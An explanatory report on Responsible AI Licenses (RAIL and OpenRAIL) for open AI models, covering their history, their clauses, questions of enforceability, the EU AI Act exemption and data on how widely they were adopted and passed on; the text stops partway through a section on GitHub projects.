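# Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL and OpenRAIL): use restrictions on open AI models and whether they can be enforced

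## What Responsible AI Licenses are and what their authors hoped for

A Responsible AI License (RAIL) lets people use an AI model, or the data, code or application around it, but forbids specific uses that the developer considers harmful. Anyone who passes the model on has to impose the same bans on the next recipient. A small group of researchers, most of them at large technology companies, launched the idea around the start of 2019. It became prominent in the summer of 2022, when two much-discussed models, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, came out under such licenses. BLOOM is a language model that covers 46 languages, and Stable Diffusion makes images from written descriptions.

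### Weights, licenses and copyleft

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The model BLOOM has 176 billion weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further for a new purpose or copy it to someone else, all without telling the developer. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model, whatever its legal terms.

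A license is permission from an owner (the licensor) for someone else (the licensee) to use something in a way that intellectual property law would otherwise reserve to the owner. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, the paper that set out the case for RAILs at length, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) point out that this permission can have limits, and that ordinary software licenses already restrict programs to a company's internal use or to particular countries. A clause about the licensee's conduct is therefore less novel than it may seem.

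Open source software licenses fall into two broad families. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets the recipient do nearly anything with the code as long as they keep the required notices. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. In *Responsible AI Licenses*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) describes the GPL as a trade in which the community gives something and expects improvements back. Neither family limits what people use the software for.

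Like a copyleft license, a RAIL requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative of it to pass on certain terms. In a RAIL, those terms are use restrictions, also called behavioral-use clauses. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* makes this comparison and gives the example of a company that trains a licensed model further to power a chatbot. The company may sell the chatbot under its own commercial license, but because the new model is a derivative of the original, that license must include the original use restrictions. Without this pass-on duty, the restrictions would bind only the first person to download the file.

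### From two sample licenses to Stable Diffusion

The founders of the RAIL Initiative met in the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. VentureBeat quoted Danish Contractor of IBM Research, Julia Haines of Google and Brent Hecht of Northwestern University in its report on the launch. Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, wrote the first two licenses, one for end users of software and one for source code. The founders' examples of violations were an insurer using a fitness app to raise its customers' premiums and someone turning a camera filter into a deepfake tool.

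Sources disagree about whether the RAIL Initiative was founded in 2018 or 2019. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives 2018, as does the RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* gives 2019, as does Contractor's article for the OECD, *Responsible AI licenses*. According to VentureBeat, the licenses came out within two weeks of the report, after most of a year of talks with Hines, and the winter conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had just ended. The gap is probably small, since talks in 2018 and publication in early 2019 would account for both dates.

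Contractor, Hines and their colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in 2020 and published it in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Much of the paper is about drafting license terms. The group rewrote principles from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI, as promises by a licensee. For example, the principle that AI must not imitate a person's appearance or voice to damage their reputation became a clause forbidding the licensee to use the technology that way. A sample license, adapted from Apache 2.0, left room for more restrictions.

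The two licenses released at the launch were written for software, which differs from a model's weights. A license for weights was written for BigScience, a one-year research workshop of about a thousand participants. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, led the workshop with support from French research institutions. The license, which BigScience (2022) dated 19 May, names "the participants of BigScience" as licensor, so it is unclear which of them would bring a case. The workshop's model, BLOOM, followed on 12 July. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, explains that the weights carry 13 use restrictions, while the source code is under Apache 2.0 and carries none.

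In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face credited the license to conversations among many BigScience participants. Contractor co-wrote the general version that followed. The Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?* introduces Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, then a lawyer at Hugging Face, as another of the drafters.

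That general version, the BigScience Open RAIL-M License of 18 August 2022, was written for anyone to use with any model. Four days later, and three months after the original language-model license, the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under an adaptation, the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). Its copyright line lists Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who developed the model, "and contributors", but the text does not identify who drafted it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* thanks the legal, ethics and technology teams at Hugging Face for their cooperation. According to the RAIL Initiative, the adapters wrote a new preamble, removed two of the restrictions and changed little else.

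The naming scheme dates from the same weeks. After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they could redistribute the model, which the license allowed. Meta had meanwhile released models under licenses that had use restrictions but allowed only research. The drafters wanted names that would distinguish the two kinds of license. Under the RAIL Initiative's convention, a license is a RAIL if it restricts uses and requires the same restrictions downstream. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor also charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the model and its derivatives as they choose, including commercially, provided they keep the restrictions. A suffix shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model, and S for source code. A license that restricts the use of both a model and its code is a RAIL-MS. The initiative acknowledges that "Open" here does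 not mean open source. The literature uses the term "responsible AI license" more loosely. McDuff and colleagues, for example, apply it to any license with use restrictions, including the one Meta wrote for its Llama 2 model.

### The case for licensing

Responsible AI Licenses were meant to let developers share a model while restricting how it is used. A large company can have lawyers write a custom contract, or keep the model on its own servers and sell access. A university group usually can do neither, so without such a license it has to publish without restrictions or not publish at all. Many developers disliked this choice, which McDuff and colleagues discuss under the heading "To release or not to release". If a model is withheld, other researchers may be unable to study it or build on it. Contractor and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which reportedly cost over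 $10 million to train. Very few organizations could build their own, so everyone else depended on the owner of such a model to share it. OpenAI had already released only a reduced version of GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, citing fears of misuse.

Contractor and colleagues argue against leaving harmful uses to the law. They say that good laws exist, such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, but that they take long deliberation by lawmakers who often have no background in computing. McDuff and colleagues claim more modestly that government is best placed to deal with a new technology in the long term and that licenses can fill the gap until it does. This case for licenses depends on timing, so it weakens wherever legislation is passed.

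The authors also argue that developers know things about a model that a general law cannot take into account. A translation system with a high error rate is harmless on holiday but dangerous in a hospital. In one example from Contractor and colleagues, developers trained a weather model on data from the northeastern United States and reported that it predicted poorly elsewhere, so the matching clause forbids its use outside that region. This argument is the most original part of the case, but it supports restrictions tailored to a particular model far better than it supports a standard list. A list written for a language model and reused for an image generator with only two deletions reflects little knowledge of the image generator's particular faults.

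Ethical guidelines were the obvious alternative to licenses. Contractor and colleagues cite a survey of 84, most of which endorsed principles such as transparency and fairness. Compliance was voluntary, which led to charges of "ethics washing", or endorsing principles for show. *Stronger Together*, by Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023), adds that an employee who breaks a company's code of ethics can expect sanctions from the company, whereas in AI it is often hard to say who is responsible. It also finds that AI charters typically state goals but seldom explain how to reach them. Model cards, in which developers describe what a model is for and where it fails, are more concrete, but a reader can ignore them without consequence. The paper therefore treats charters, model cards and licenses as complements. At BigScience, the charter set out the values, the model card described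 the model's known limits, and the license turned some of both into obligations.

BigScience first discussed a simpler license that would forbid commercial use, according to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022). The participants dropped the idea because they could not settle what counted as commercial, and because whether a use was for profit often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. That seems right, since people can harass others without making money from it. The participants instead chose to name the harmful applications directly, and called the result a "legal tool" for community control over misuse. They also hoped that it would inform later regulation.

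### Lawsuits and norms

These texts express two different hopes, which their authors do not always keep separate. One is that a licensor could go to court and win. The preamble of *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* states that the restrictions are there so that the licensor can enforce the license, and Contractor and colleagues write that a licensor could sue for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property rights. They acknowledge that enforcement is difficult. A company that offers a model over the internet can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but a developer without such technical control can only threaten legal action, and an independent developer is badly placed to threaten a large corporation. "Licenses are only useful if they are enforced," they write, and they warn that unenforced licenses could make ethics washing worse. They suggest public lists of violations and lawyers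 who work for free. The RAIL Initiative treats court as the exception. It says a licensor should first talk to the violator and, if that fails, can ask the website that hosts an offending derivative to take it down.

The other hope is that use restrictions will become norms. Muñoz Ferrandis argues that software licenses work as social institutions. Most developers respect the GPL because they understand what it stands for, whatever its detailed clauses say, and use restrictions could in time gain the same standing as they pass from license to license. On this view "Enforcement is not a duty" but an option, open to every redistributor as well as the original developer, since each redistributor becomes a licensor to the next user.

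The licenses might also deter misuse. Corporate lawyers review the license of any software their company adopts, so Contractor and colleagues expect companies to police themselves to avoid expensive litigation. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post announcing the general license, calls the restrictions a deterrent even if nobody enforces them, because somebody always might. It also acknowledges that the restrictions may not stop misuse of an openly released model. This matters because people worry less about firms with careful legal departments than about users such as someone making deepfakes at home under a false name, who has little reason to fear a lawsuit from a research workshop. Norms can work without lawsuits, but only if people notice the terms and pass them on. By 2025, several of the same advocates were calling for better ways to find out whether users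 followed the clauses (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*).

### Four adopters

Four developers who chose these licenses described the same dilemma as the advocates when McDuff and colleagues interviewed them for 30 minutes each. The four had between 8 and 30 years of experience in AI and had released language and code models, or robotics and computer vision software, under a responsible AI license within the previous two years. One was willing to release openly but worried about what people would do with the model. Another said that existing open source licenses "didn't perfectly match our mission", and a roboticist wanted terms about physical destruction, which other licenses lacked.

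They also found the legal work hard. One said licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it did not have. Another decided against modifying an open source license because users would struggle to tell the variants apart. The interviewers took this as support for standard clauses and for a tool that assembles a license from ticked boxes.

Four interviews can show that some adopters shared the advocates' reasoning, but not how common that reasoning was. All four were with adopters of such a license, which left out developers who had considered one and rejected it, as well as anyone who had received a model under one. The interviewers were hardly neutral either, since Contractor, Jernite and Muñoz Ferrandis were among the paper's authors. One of the nine questions was about what the restrictions would achieve, but the published analysis is mostly about why people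 chose a license and how they adapted it. Even full answers to that question would have recorded only what adopters expected the restrictions to do.

The expectations themselves are specific enough to check:

- Developers who would otherwise have withheld a model, or released it without limits, choose a RAIL.
- People who redistribute a model or publish a derivative keep the use restrictions in their own terms.
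- Licensors find out about violations and act on them, by a complaint, a takedown or a suit.
- A court, if a case reaches one, holds the violator to the restrictions.
- Some people who would have put a model to a forbidden use refrain because of the license.
- Use restrictions settle into a few standard forms that developers recognize, as they recognize MIT and the GPL.

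## How the license text restricts use and binds later users

The BLOOM license and *CreativeML Open RAIL-M*, its adaptation for Stable Diffusion, have almost the same text. Each has a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and an attachment listing the forbidden uses.

### Permissions and bans

Paragraph 2 gives the recipient a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to copy the model, build on it, sublicense it and distribute it. Paragraph 3 adds a similar patent license, which ends if the recipient files a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes a patent. For Stable Diffusion, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced earlier terms that allowed only research and forbade people to share the weights without the authors' consent. The new terms allow commercial use, although the release notes advise against building products on the weights without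 extra safety measures. That advice is not one of the license's use restrictions, so ignoring it does not breach the license.

The copyright permission is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, which include the bans in Attachment A. BLOOM's license lists 13 bans and Stable Diffusion's lists 11.

| Subject | Forbidden by both licenses | Forbidden only by the BLOOM license |
|---|---|---|
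| Law | Any use that breaks an applicable law | |
| Harmful content | False information meant to harm others; personal information that someone could use to harm an individual; defaming, disparaging or harassing people | Spreading text without a notice that a machine wrote it; impersonating people |
| Vulnerable people | Exploiting or harming minors; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort behavior in a harmful way | |
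| Decisions about people | Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights or create binding obligations; discrimination by legally protected traits; discrimination or harm based on social behavior or personality | |
| Professional fields | Medical advice and the interpretation of medical results; information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes | |

The two missing bans are an odd omission from an image generator's license, since the general BigScience license has versions of both that suit images. The RAIL Initiative's copy of that license gives deepfakes as an example of impersonation. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion to make a fake photograph of a politician therefore breaches its license only if another ban applies, such as the one on false content meant to harm others.

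BigScience participants wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they drew the bans from BLOOM's model card, their own opinions, scientific evidence and pending regulation, including Annex III of the draft EU AI Act. The annex lists high-risk uses, such as law enforcement and asylum decisions, that the Act permits under conditions but the license prohibits.

Neither license bans weapons or military use. McDuff and colleagues compared seven such licenses and found that this is one of the main points on which the licenses differ. The seven included BigScience's general license, the licenses of the language models Llama 2 and Falcon, and one for a robotics platform called GRID. Two of the researchers independently labeled 77 clauses by subject, and the team reduced these to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the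 law, and most had one on privacy. Only some restricted healthcare or military uses.

The merging partly explains this overlap. One of the 22 restrictions forbids medical advice from an unaccredited system but makes exceptions for supervised research and for oversight by a medical professional. The comparison lists BigScience's license as having this restriction, but that license's medical ban has no exceptions. Licenses that cover the same subject can therefore differ in what they allow.

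### How the bans reach later users

Under paragraph 4, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must meet four conditions. They must include the bans as "an enforceable provision" in any legal agreement about the model's use, and notify recipients of the bans. They must also supply a copy of the license, mark any files they have changed and keep the existing copyright notices. Distribution includes offering the model over the internet, so the conditions apply even to a company that keeps the file on its own servers and offers only online access. In this respect the licenses are stricter than the ordinary GPL, which lets a company run a modified program as a web service without sharing it.

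Paragraph 5 obliges distributors to require their users to comply with the same paragraph, so users who pass the model on take on this obligation too. Each distributor can add bans but cannot remove any. According to McDuff and colleagues, a product that combines components under different responsible AI licenses will most likely have to follow the stricter set, and a component under the GPL may rule out using an OpenRAIL.

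The definition of a derivative includes modified copies and any model made by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of the original so that the new model performs similarly. Training on another model's outputs can therefore be enough. If a developer has BLOOM write 100,000 answers and trains a small model on them to answer in the same way, the small model is a derivative even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights. A detector of machine-written text trained on the same answers is probably not a derivative, because it does not perform similarly to BLOOM. If someone finds BLOOM's text on a website and trains a model to imitate BLOOM without having seen the license, the resulting model fits the definition, but whether the license binds its maker depends on contract and copyright law.

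The terms on ordinary outputs are looser, since under paragraph 6 the licensor claims no rights in them except as the license provides, and nobody has to attach the use restrictions to them. But the paragraph also makes the user "accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses," which is harsher. Read literally, this makes a person who posts a picture responsible for what strangers do with it, even though that person has no duty to tell them what the license forbids.

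Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. The RAIL Initiative points to this paragraph as one way to respond to violations. It is hard to see how this would work for a downloaded model, because the licensor has no connection to a weights file on someone else's computer. The paragraph also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended this requirement for critical failures, where an old version might cause harm. Some people in the AI community objected that users might have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse, and a later variant called OpenRAIL++-M dropped the requirement.

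Neither license specifies the consequences of misuse. Only a patent suit ends any permission. Neither license has a clause terminating it after a forbidden use, a period for correcting the violation, or a choice of law or court. A licensor would have to argue either that the copyright permission never covered the forbidden use or that the user broke a promise, and courts treat those two claims differently. Paragraph 12 helps the licensor a little by keeping the remaining bans in force if a court strikes one down.

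### A chatbot in a clinic

Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM (trains it further) to make a customer-service chatbot. It hosts the chatbot and sells access to a clinic, whose staff paste in blood-test results and ask what they mean.

By downloading BLOOM, the company becomes a licensee of the BigScience participants. It pays them nothing, but it must respect the 13 bans and make reasonable efforts to keep the model up to date. The license permits fine-tuning. The chatbot is a derivative, and opening it to customers counts as distribution, so the company must then also meet the duties in paragraphs 4 and 5. One of these duties fits a hosted service badly, because the company must give a copy of the license to "Third Party recipients of the Model", but a clinic that types questions into a web page receives only answers. A careful company would still link to the license.

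By accepting the company's terms of service, the clinic promises the company not to use the chatbot for "medical results interpretation". Its staff break that promise the first time they use the chatbot to interpret a blood test, even if a doctor checks every answer. The clinic may also owe this duty directly to BigScience, because the license defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model in an application such as a chatbot.

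The company is also clearly in breach if it left the medical ban out of its terms. If it advertised the chatbot to clinics for reading test results, it arguably put the model to a forbidden use itself. The answer is less clear if it included the ban but did nothing after noticing the clinic's questions in its logs. It had a duty to "require" compliance, and the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, asks whether such a duty means calling out violators, threatening them or suing them. "I could argue it both ways," he writes about the same wording in the general license. The Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom takes the stricter view in its compliance guide, *BigScience RAIL Guide*, which tells service providers to take measures against misuse by their users. Muñoz Ferrandis, by contrast, considers enforcement optional.

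The company can cut the clinic off, which is the quickest remedy in the example. BigScience can complain to the company if the company failed to pass on the bans. It is less clear whether BigScience could take action against the clinic, since paragraph 4 requires an "enforceable" provision without specifying who should be able to enforce it. The patient whose results the chatbot misread has the most at stake but no role in the license. Mitchell sketches a stronger license that would require downstream developers to enforce the bans and report suspected violations to the developers before them, and would let the people harmed enforce the terms. The 2022 drafters did none of this explicitly, and Mitchell wonders how much of their aim was to express ethical concern.

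### Vague words and harmless uses

The clinic's use, at least, is clearly banned. The lawyer Kate Downing argued in 2023 that many of the clauses are too vague and also prohibit harmless uses. The wording supports both complaints.

Some of the restrictions in BLOOM's license are vague. The ban on disparaging others could cover a scathing restaurant review, although the phrase "or otherwise harass others" suggests that the drafters meant something worse. Personal information "that can be used to harm an individual" could describe any list of home addresses, whatever the compiler's intent. The scope of the ban on breaking any applicable law depends on local law, so where criticizing the government is a crime, using BLOOM to write the criticism also breaches the license.

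The bans are too broad largely because of how they define harm. Some depend on the user's purpose, as with false information, and some on the effect, as with discrimination. The medical and law-enforcement bans require neither a bad purpose nor a bad effect. A charity that uses BLOOM to translate a leaflet on treating a fever is providing medical advice. An asylum seeker who uses it to translate a personal statement is generating information for an asylum process, which is an awkward result for a multilingual model. The law-enforcement clause, which also covers asylum, gives examples such as predicting that someone will commit a crime, and a sympathetic reader could limit the ban to uses of that kind. But the examples follow the words "such as", so they don't clearly narrow it.

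In the feedback thread that yjernite opened, one commenter objected that the ban on unlabeled machine text affected the entire field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. A label identifying the text as machine-written would draw attention to what the method is supposed to conceal.

The RAIL Initiative answers that people with a harmless but restricted use should ask the licensor for permission. It does not want the license to hold back new uses, and it expects licensors to be flexible. A user who has fixed the fault behind a restriction can likewise ask for a separate license. This is reasonable when a single company owns the model and responds to requests, but it suits BLOOM poorly because the licensor is the workshop's participants as a group. The clinic would probably need the company's consent as well, because the company's own terms repeat the ban,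 and the company cannot drop it without breaching its duty to BigScience. Asking permission also does not help people who cannot tell that they need it.

The RAIL Initiative stresses that licensors choose their own restrictions, and it recommends an open source license to anyone who thinks that would suit their model better. Yet on its page of sample licenses, it advises against changing the restrictions without a legal expert, so that they "remain valid legal clauses", and the small teams the licenses were meant for are the least likely to have such an expert.

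McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which a license generator would start from a mandatory set of bans and offer further ones by subject, such as privacy or health. They argue that without some standard, it is hard for licensors to judge how restrictive to be and for licensees to tell what they may do. MIT and Apache 2.0 owe much of their influence to being standard. The proposal would certainly reduce the amount of reading. If every license used the same ban on disparagement, people would need to work out its meaning only once, and guidance on one license would apply to all. But standardization does not make a vague word precise, and a badly drafted standard clause does more damage than a badly drafted custom one. The medical exceptions in the 22-restriction list seem to me a better model for fixing such clauses than uniformity alone, because they separate supervised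 uses from dangerous ones.

### "Open" without being open source

The use restrictions also keep these licenses from being open source in the established sense. The sixth criterion of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition bars a license from restricting the fields in which people use the software. It has no exception for harmful fields, so a license with a better list of bans would still fail it. The organization's 2024 definition of open source AI likewise requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The RAIL Initiative tells users whose purpose is restricted but harmless to ask for permission. The rule against use restrictions lets developers combine open source components from hundreds of strangers, because none of those strangers can limit what the result is used for.

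OpenRAIL's drafters concede the point, as does BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a page on a later license for code-writing models. They argue that "open" is a broader word that fits any model people can freely obtain, change and share, as long as the use restrictions stay in place. The RAIL Initiative adds that it would rather work on combining openness with responsibility than argue about what counts as open.

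Others have debated whether these licenses should be called "open". The Open Source Initiative's webinar summary, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, records the suggestion that models with use restrictions should go by another name, such as "responsible source", to avoid diluting the established term. The organization's post *On the emerging landscape of open AI* raises the question of whether definitions of open licensing should change to accept responsible licensing "as a flavor of open". The critics have the better case on the label, because "open" applied to a software license has suggested freedom of use for decades, and the drafters had to explain that they meant something else.

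### The exemption in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, whether a model's license counts as open source has legal consequences. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but lifts some of those duties for models under a "free and open-source licence". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an exempt provider need not maintain technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose such a risk.

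The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties allow licenses to include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights (paragraph 84). These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Read alone, paragraph 80 appears to rule out OpenRAIL, because it calls for a license that allows use "without any restrictions" apart from terms on attribution and on distribution under the same or comparable conditions.

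Lawyers have given the two passages different weight. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* highlights that some safety restrictions are allowed, while Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* summarizes the general rule against restricting use but omits the safety exception. The safety exception would have little effect if the general rule were absolute, so the more natural reading is that the open-source exemption allows some use restrictions.

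It is still unclear whether the 2022 licenses qualify, because the test applies to particular terms. The bans on exploiting minors and on discrimination are plainly connected to fundamental rights. A ban on all medical advice, including advice under a doctor's supervision, is harder to call proportionate, and a ban on disparaging people is hardly an objective criterion. The duty to use the latest version does not obviously fit among the permitted restrictions. A provider that adopted all of these terms could not be confident of the exemption, but it would have a good argument if it kept only a short list of precisely worded safety bans.

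Some later licenses more clearly fail to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines give two examples of disqualifying terms: restricting use to research and setting thresholds based on the number of users. Llama 2's license has such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties with fines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

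## How widely the licenses spread and whether their terms were followed

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, where people who upload a model can label it with a license. From these labels, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with a RAIL in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, or 1% of the models with any license. The number rose to 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 of 174,163 (24.0%) in January 2024. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, at 38.1%, while MIT had 17.5%. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) gives lower OpenRAIL shares for the first two dates, 0.5% and 7%.

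RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. The number of models under each license is a better measure of what people publish than of what they use, because a small personal experiment has the same weight as BLOOM.

### Growth after Stable Diffusion

Much of the early growth probably came from Stable Diffusion. McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion. They did not count its derivatives separately, so its exact share of the growth can't be calculated from their figures. But the timing fits. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, rose from under 1% to 20% of Hugging Face downloads within a year. Hobbyists published thousands of variants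 and small add-ons for particular artistic styles.

Anyone who publishes a derivative of Stable Diffusion has to keep its use restrictions, so a RAIL label on a derivative may show only that its maker followed the rules or copied the label. It does not show that the maker compared the options and preferred a RAIL. Advocates hoped developers would choose these licenses over releasing models without limits or not releasing them at all, but the 41,700 labels don't measure how often they did.

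By 2025 RAILs' share had fallen by about half. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They reported shares of 12.1% for RAILs and 61.5% for open source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than 650,000. About 79,000 models therefore had a RAIL, nearly twice as many as in January 2024.

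The two studies define RAILs differently. The 2024 study counted 3,566 models under Llama 2's license separately from RAILs, while the 2025 study counts every license with use restrictions as a RAIL, including those of Llama and Gemma (Google's open-weight family). Adding the Llama 2 models to the earlier figure gives 45,266, or 26%, so the fall was larger than the difference between the two studies' figures.

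In another count from about the same time, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed 114,797 of 605,367 licensed models, or 19.0%, in a category for licenses written specifically for machine learning. That is about 36,000 more models than McDuff and colleagues' percentage implies, out of a smaller total. McDuff and colleagues may have missed some of the licenses that their definition covers.

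| Date of count | Source | Licenses counted | Models | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues | RAIL and Llama 2 | 45,266 | 26.0% |
| April 2025 | Jewitt and colleagues | Machine-learning licenses | 114,797 | 19.0% |
| 2025 | McDuff and colleagues | Any license with use restrictions | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

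On either 2025 count, the number of models with use restrictions rose, but their share of licensed models fell because the number under other licenses grew faster. McDuff and colleagues' figures imply that the number of licensed models grew by about 476,000 after January 2024, and that only about 7% of the increase had use restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues' figures imply about 16%. Both are well below the earlier 26%.

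The main reason is probably that people began building on different models. Longpre and colleagues found that image generators fell from 27.9% of downloads in 2023 to 23.0% in 2025, while text generators rose from 11.0% to 20.3%. Many of the popular new text models had permissive licenses. According to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama. McDuff and colleagues list Qwen among the families with open source licenses and no use restrictions.

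RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 2.9 million models as of May 2026. Almost 70% had no license. Among the rest, OpenRAIL was the third most common license family, MIT having overtaken it since January 2024. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which cannot approve licenses with use restrictions.

In a study by Longpre and colleagues, trained annotators classified 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which together account for about half of all downloads. Among these models, the share of downloads under licenses with an acceptable-use policy (a list of permitted and forbidden uses) also fell, from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. The paper's discussion describes licenses with use conditions as increasing, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

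### Developers who changed their licenses

Some prominent developers dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 language model with them but released its next major model, R1, under the MIT license. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, first released its Dolma text dataset under its own license with use restrictions, then switched to an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. As Dolma shows, restrictions passed on from an early component limit what developers can do with everything they build from it, even if they don't object to the restrictions themselves.

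McDuff and colleagues also say that Stable Diffusion went from a license with use restrictions to an open source license and back. But in the August 2022 release, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* replaced research-only terms, not an open source license. Stable Diffusion is therefore a weaker example of a developer changing its mind than DeepSeek or Dolma.

They attribute such switches to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. That may be part of the explanation, but a developer who wants as many users as possible has reason to prefer the MIT license even if the alternative is clear. Microsoft took a middle course with its Phi models, releasing the weights under an open source license and adding guidance that asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. Users can ignore that guidance without breaching the license.

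Developers continued to depart from standard open source terms in 2026, though not always to restrict use. RedMonk found that some models from the French company Mistral and some in the Kimi family use a "Modified MIT License". It judges that the modifications make the license neither MIT nor open source.

### Custom licenses and a standard

Some people still wanted custom restrictions. In March 2024 the advocates released an online version of the license generator they had proposed. Each license it produces contains ten mandatory bans, and users can add up to 15 more. People created 308 licenses with it over 14 months, not counting those that McDuff and colleagues excluded as obvious tests. More than half covered a model, and nearly half covered source code, on which use restrictions had been rare. The least chosen optional bans were those on activities that risk death or injury.

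This is modest evidence of demand, because people can generate a license without releasing anything under it. McDuff and colleagues do list real projects, including software that recognizes salmon and a text-to-video model from the chipmaker AMD. The most popular license type was ResearchRAIL, which allows only research, so many users of the generator evidently wanted tighter control than OpenRAIL offers.

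The engineering association IEEE has published a standard on these licenses, IEEE 2840. McDuff and colleagues hope it will make the wording more consistent and adoption easier to track. They measured how many two-word sequences the bans in existing licenses had in common, and found that most licenses overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other. They regard this as convergence, but 10% is a small overlap, which suggests that the wording is not yet consistent. BigScience, Meta and Google all prohibit harassment, for example, but each words the ban differently.

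### What happened to the terms in derivatives

The restrictions can influence later users only if those users learn of them. Fine-tuned models are a good test of whether developers pass the restrictions on, because publishing one clearly triggers the duty to do so. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the license labels of fine-tuned models and their parents in 320,065 pairs. The labels differed in about 15% of the pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. When derivatives of Gemma-licensed models changed labels, the new label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market and social pressures toward openness matter more to developers than the threat of legal action.

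The results for OpenRAIL are more mixed. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fits how licenses changed from models to their derivatives. Stable Diffusion's license is near the start, which suggests that derivatives tended to lose it. BLOOM's license is in the middle, after MIT. The general "openrail" label is near the end, after Apache 2.0, so some developers apparently added it to derivatives of models that had no use restrictions.

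The 15% figure averages all licenses together, so it does not show how many OpenRAIL derivatives lost their label. A changed label is not always a breach, since an OpenRAIL lets people release a derivative under their own license if they keep the original use restrictions. But someone who sees only an Apache 2.0 label has no reason to suspect that any use is forbidden. RedMonk points out that some models labeled Apache were trained using Llama, and that their makers had no right to offer them on those terms.

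### From models to applications

Retention looks far worse in software that uses the models. For a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues took 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for Python code that named them. They then checked the structure of the code to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They used ScanCode, a license-detection program, to search each project for license files and notices.

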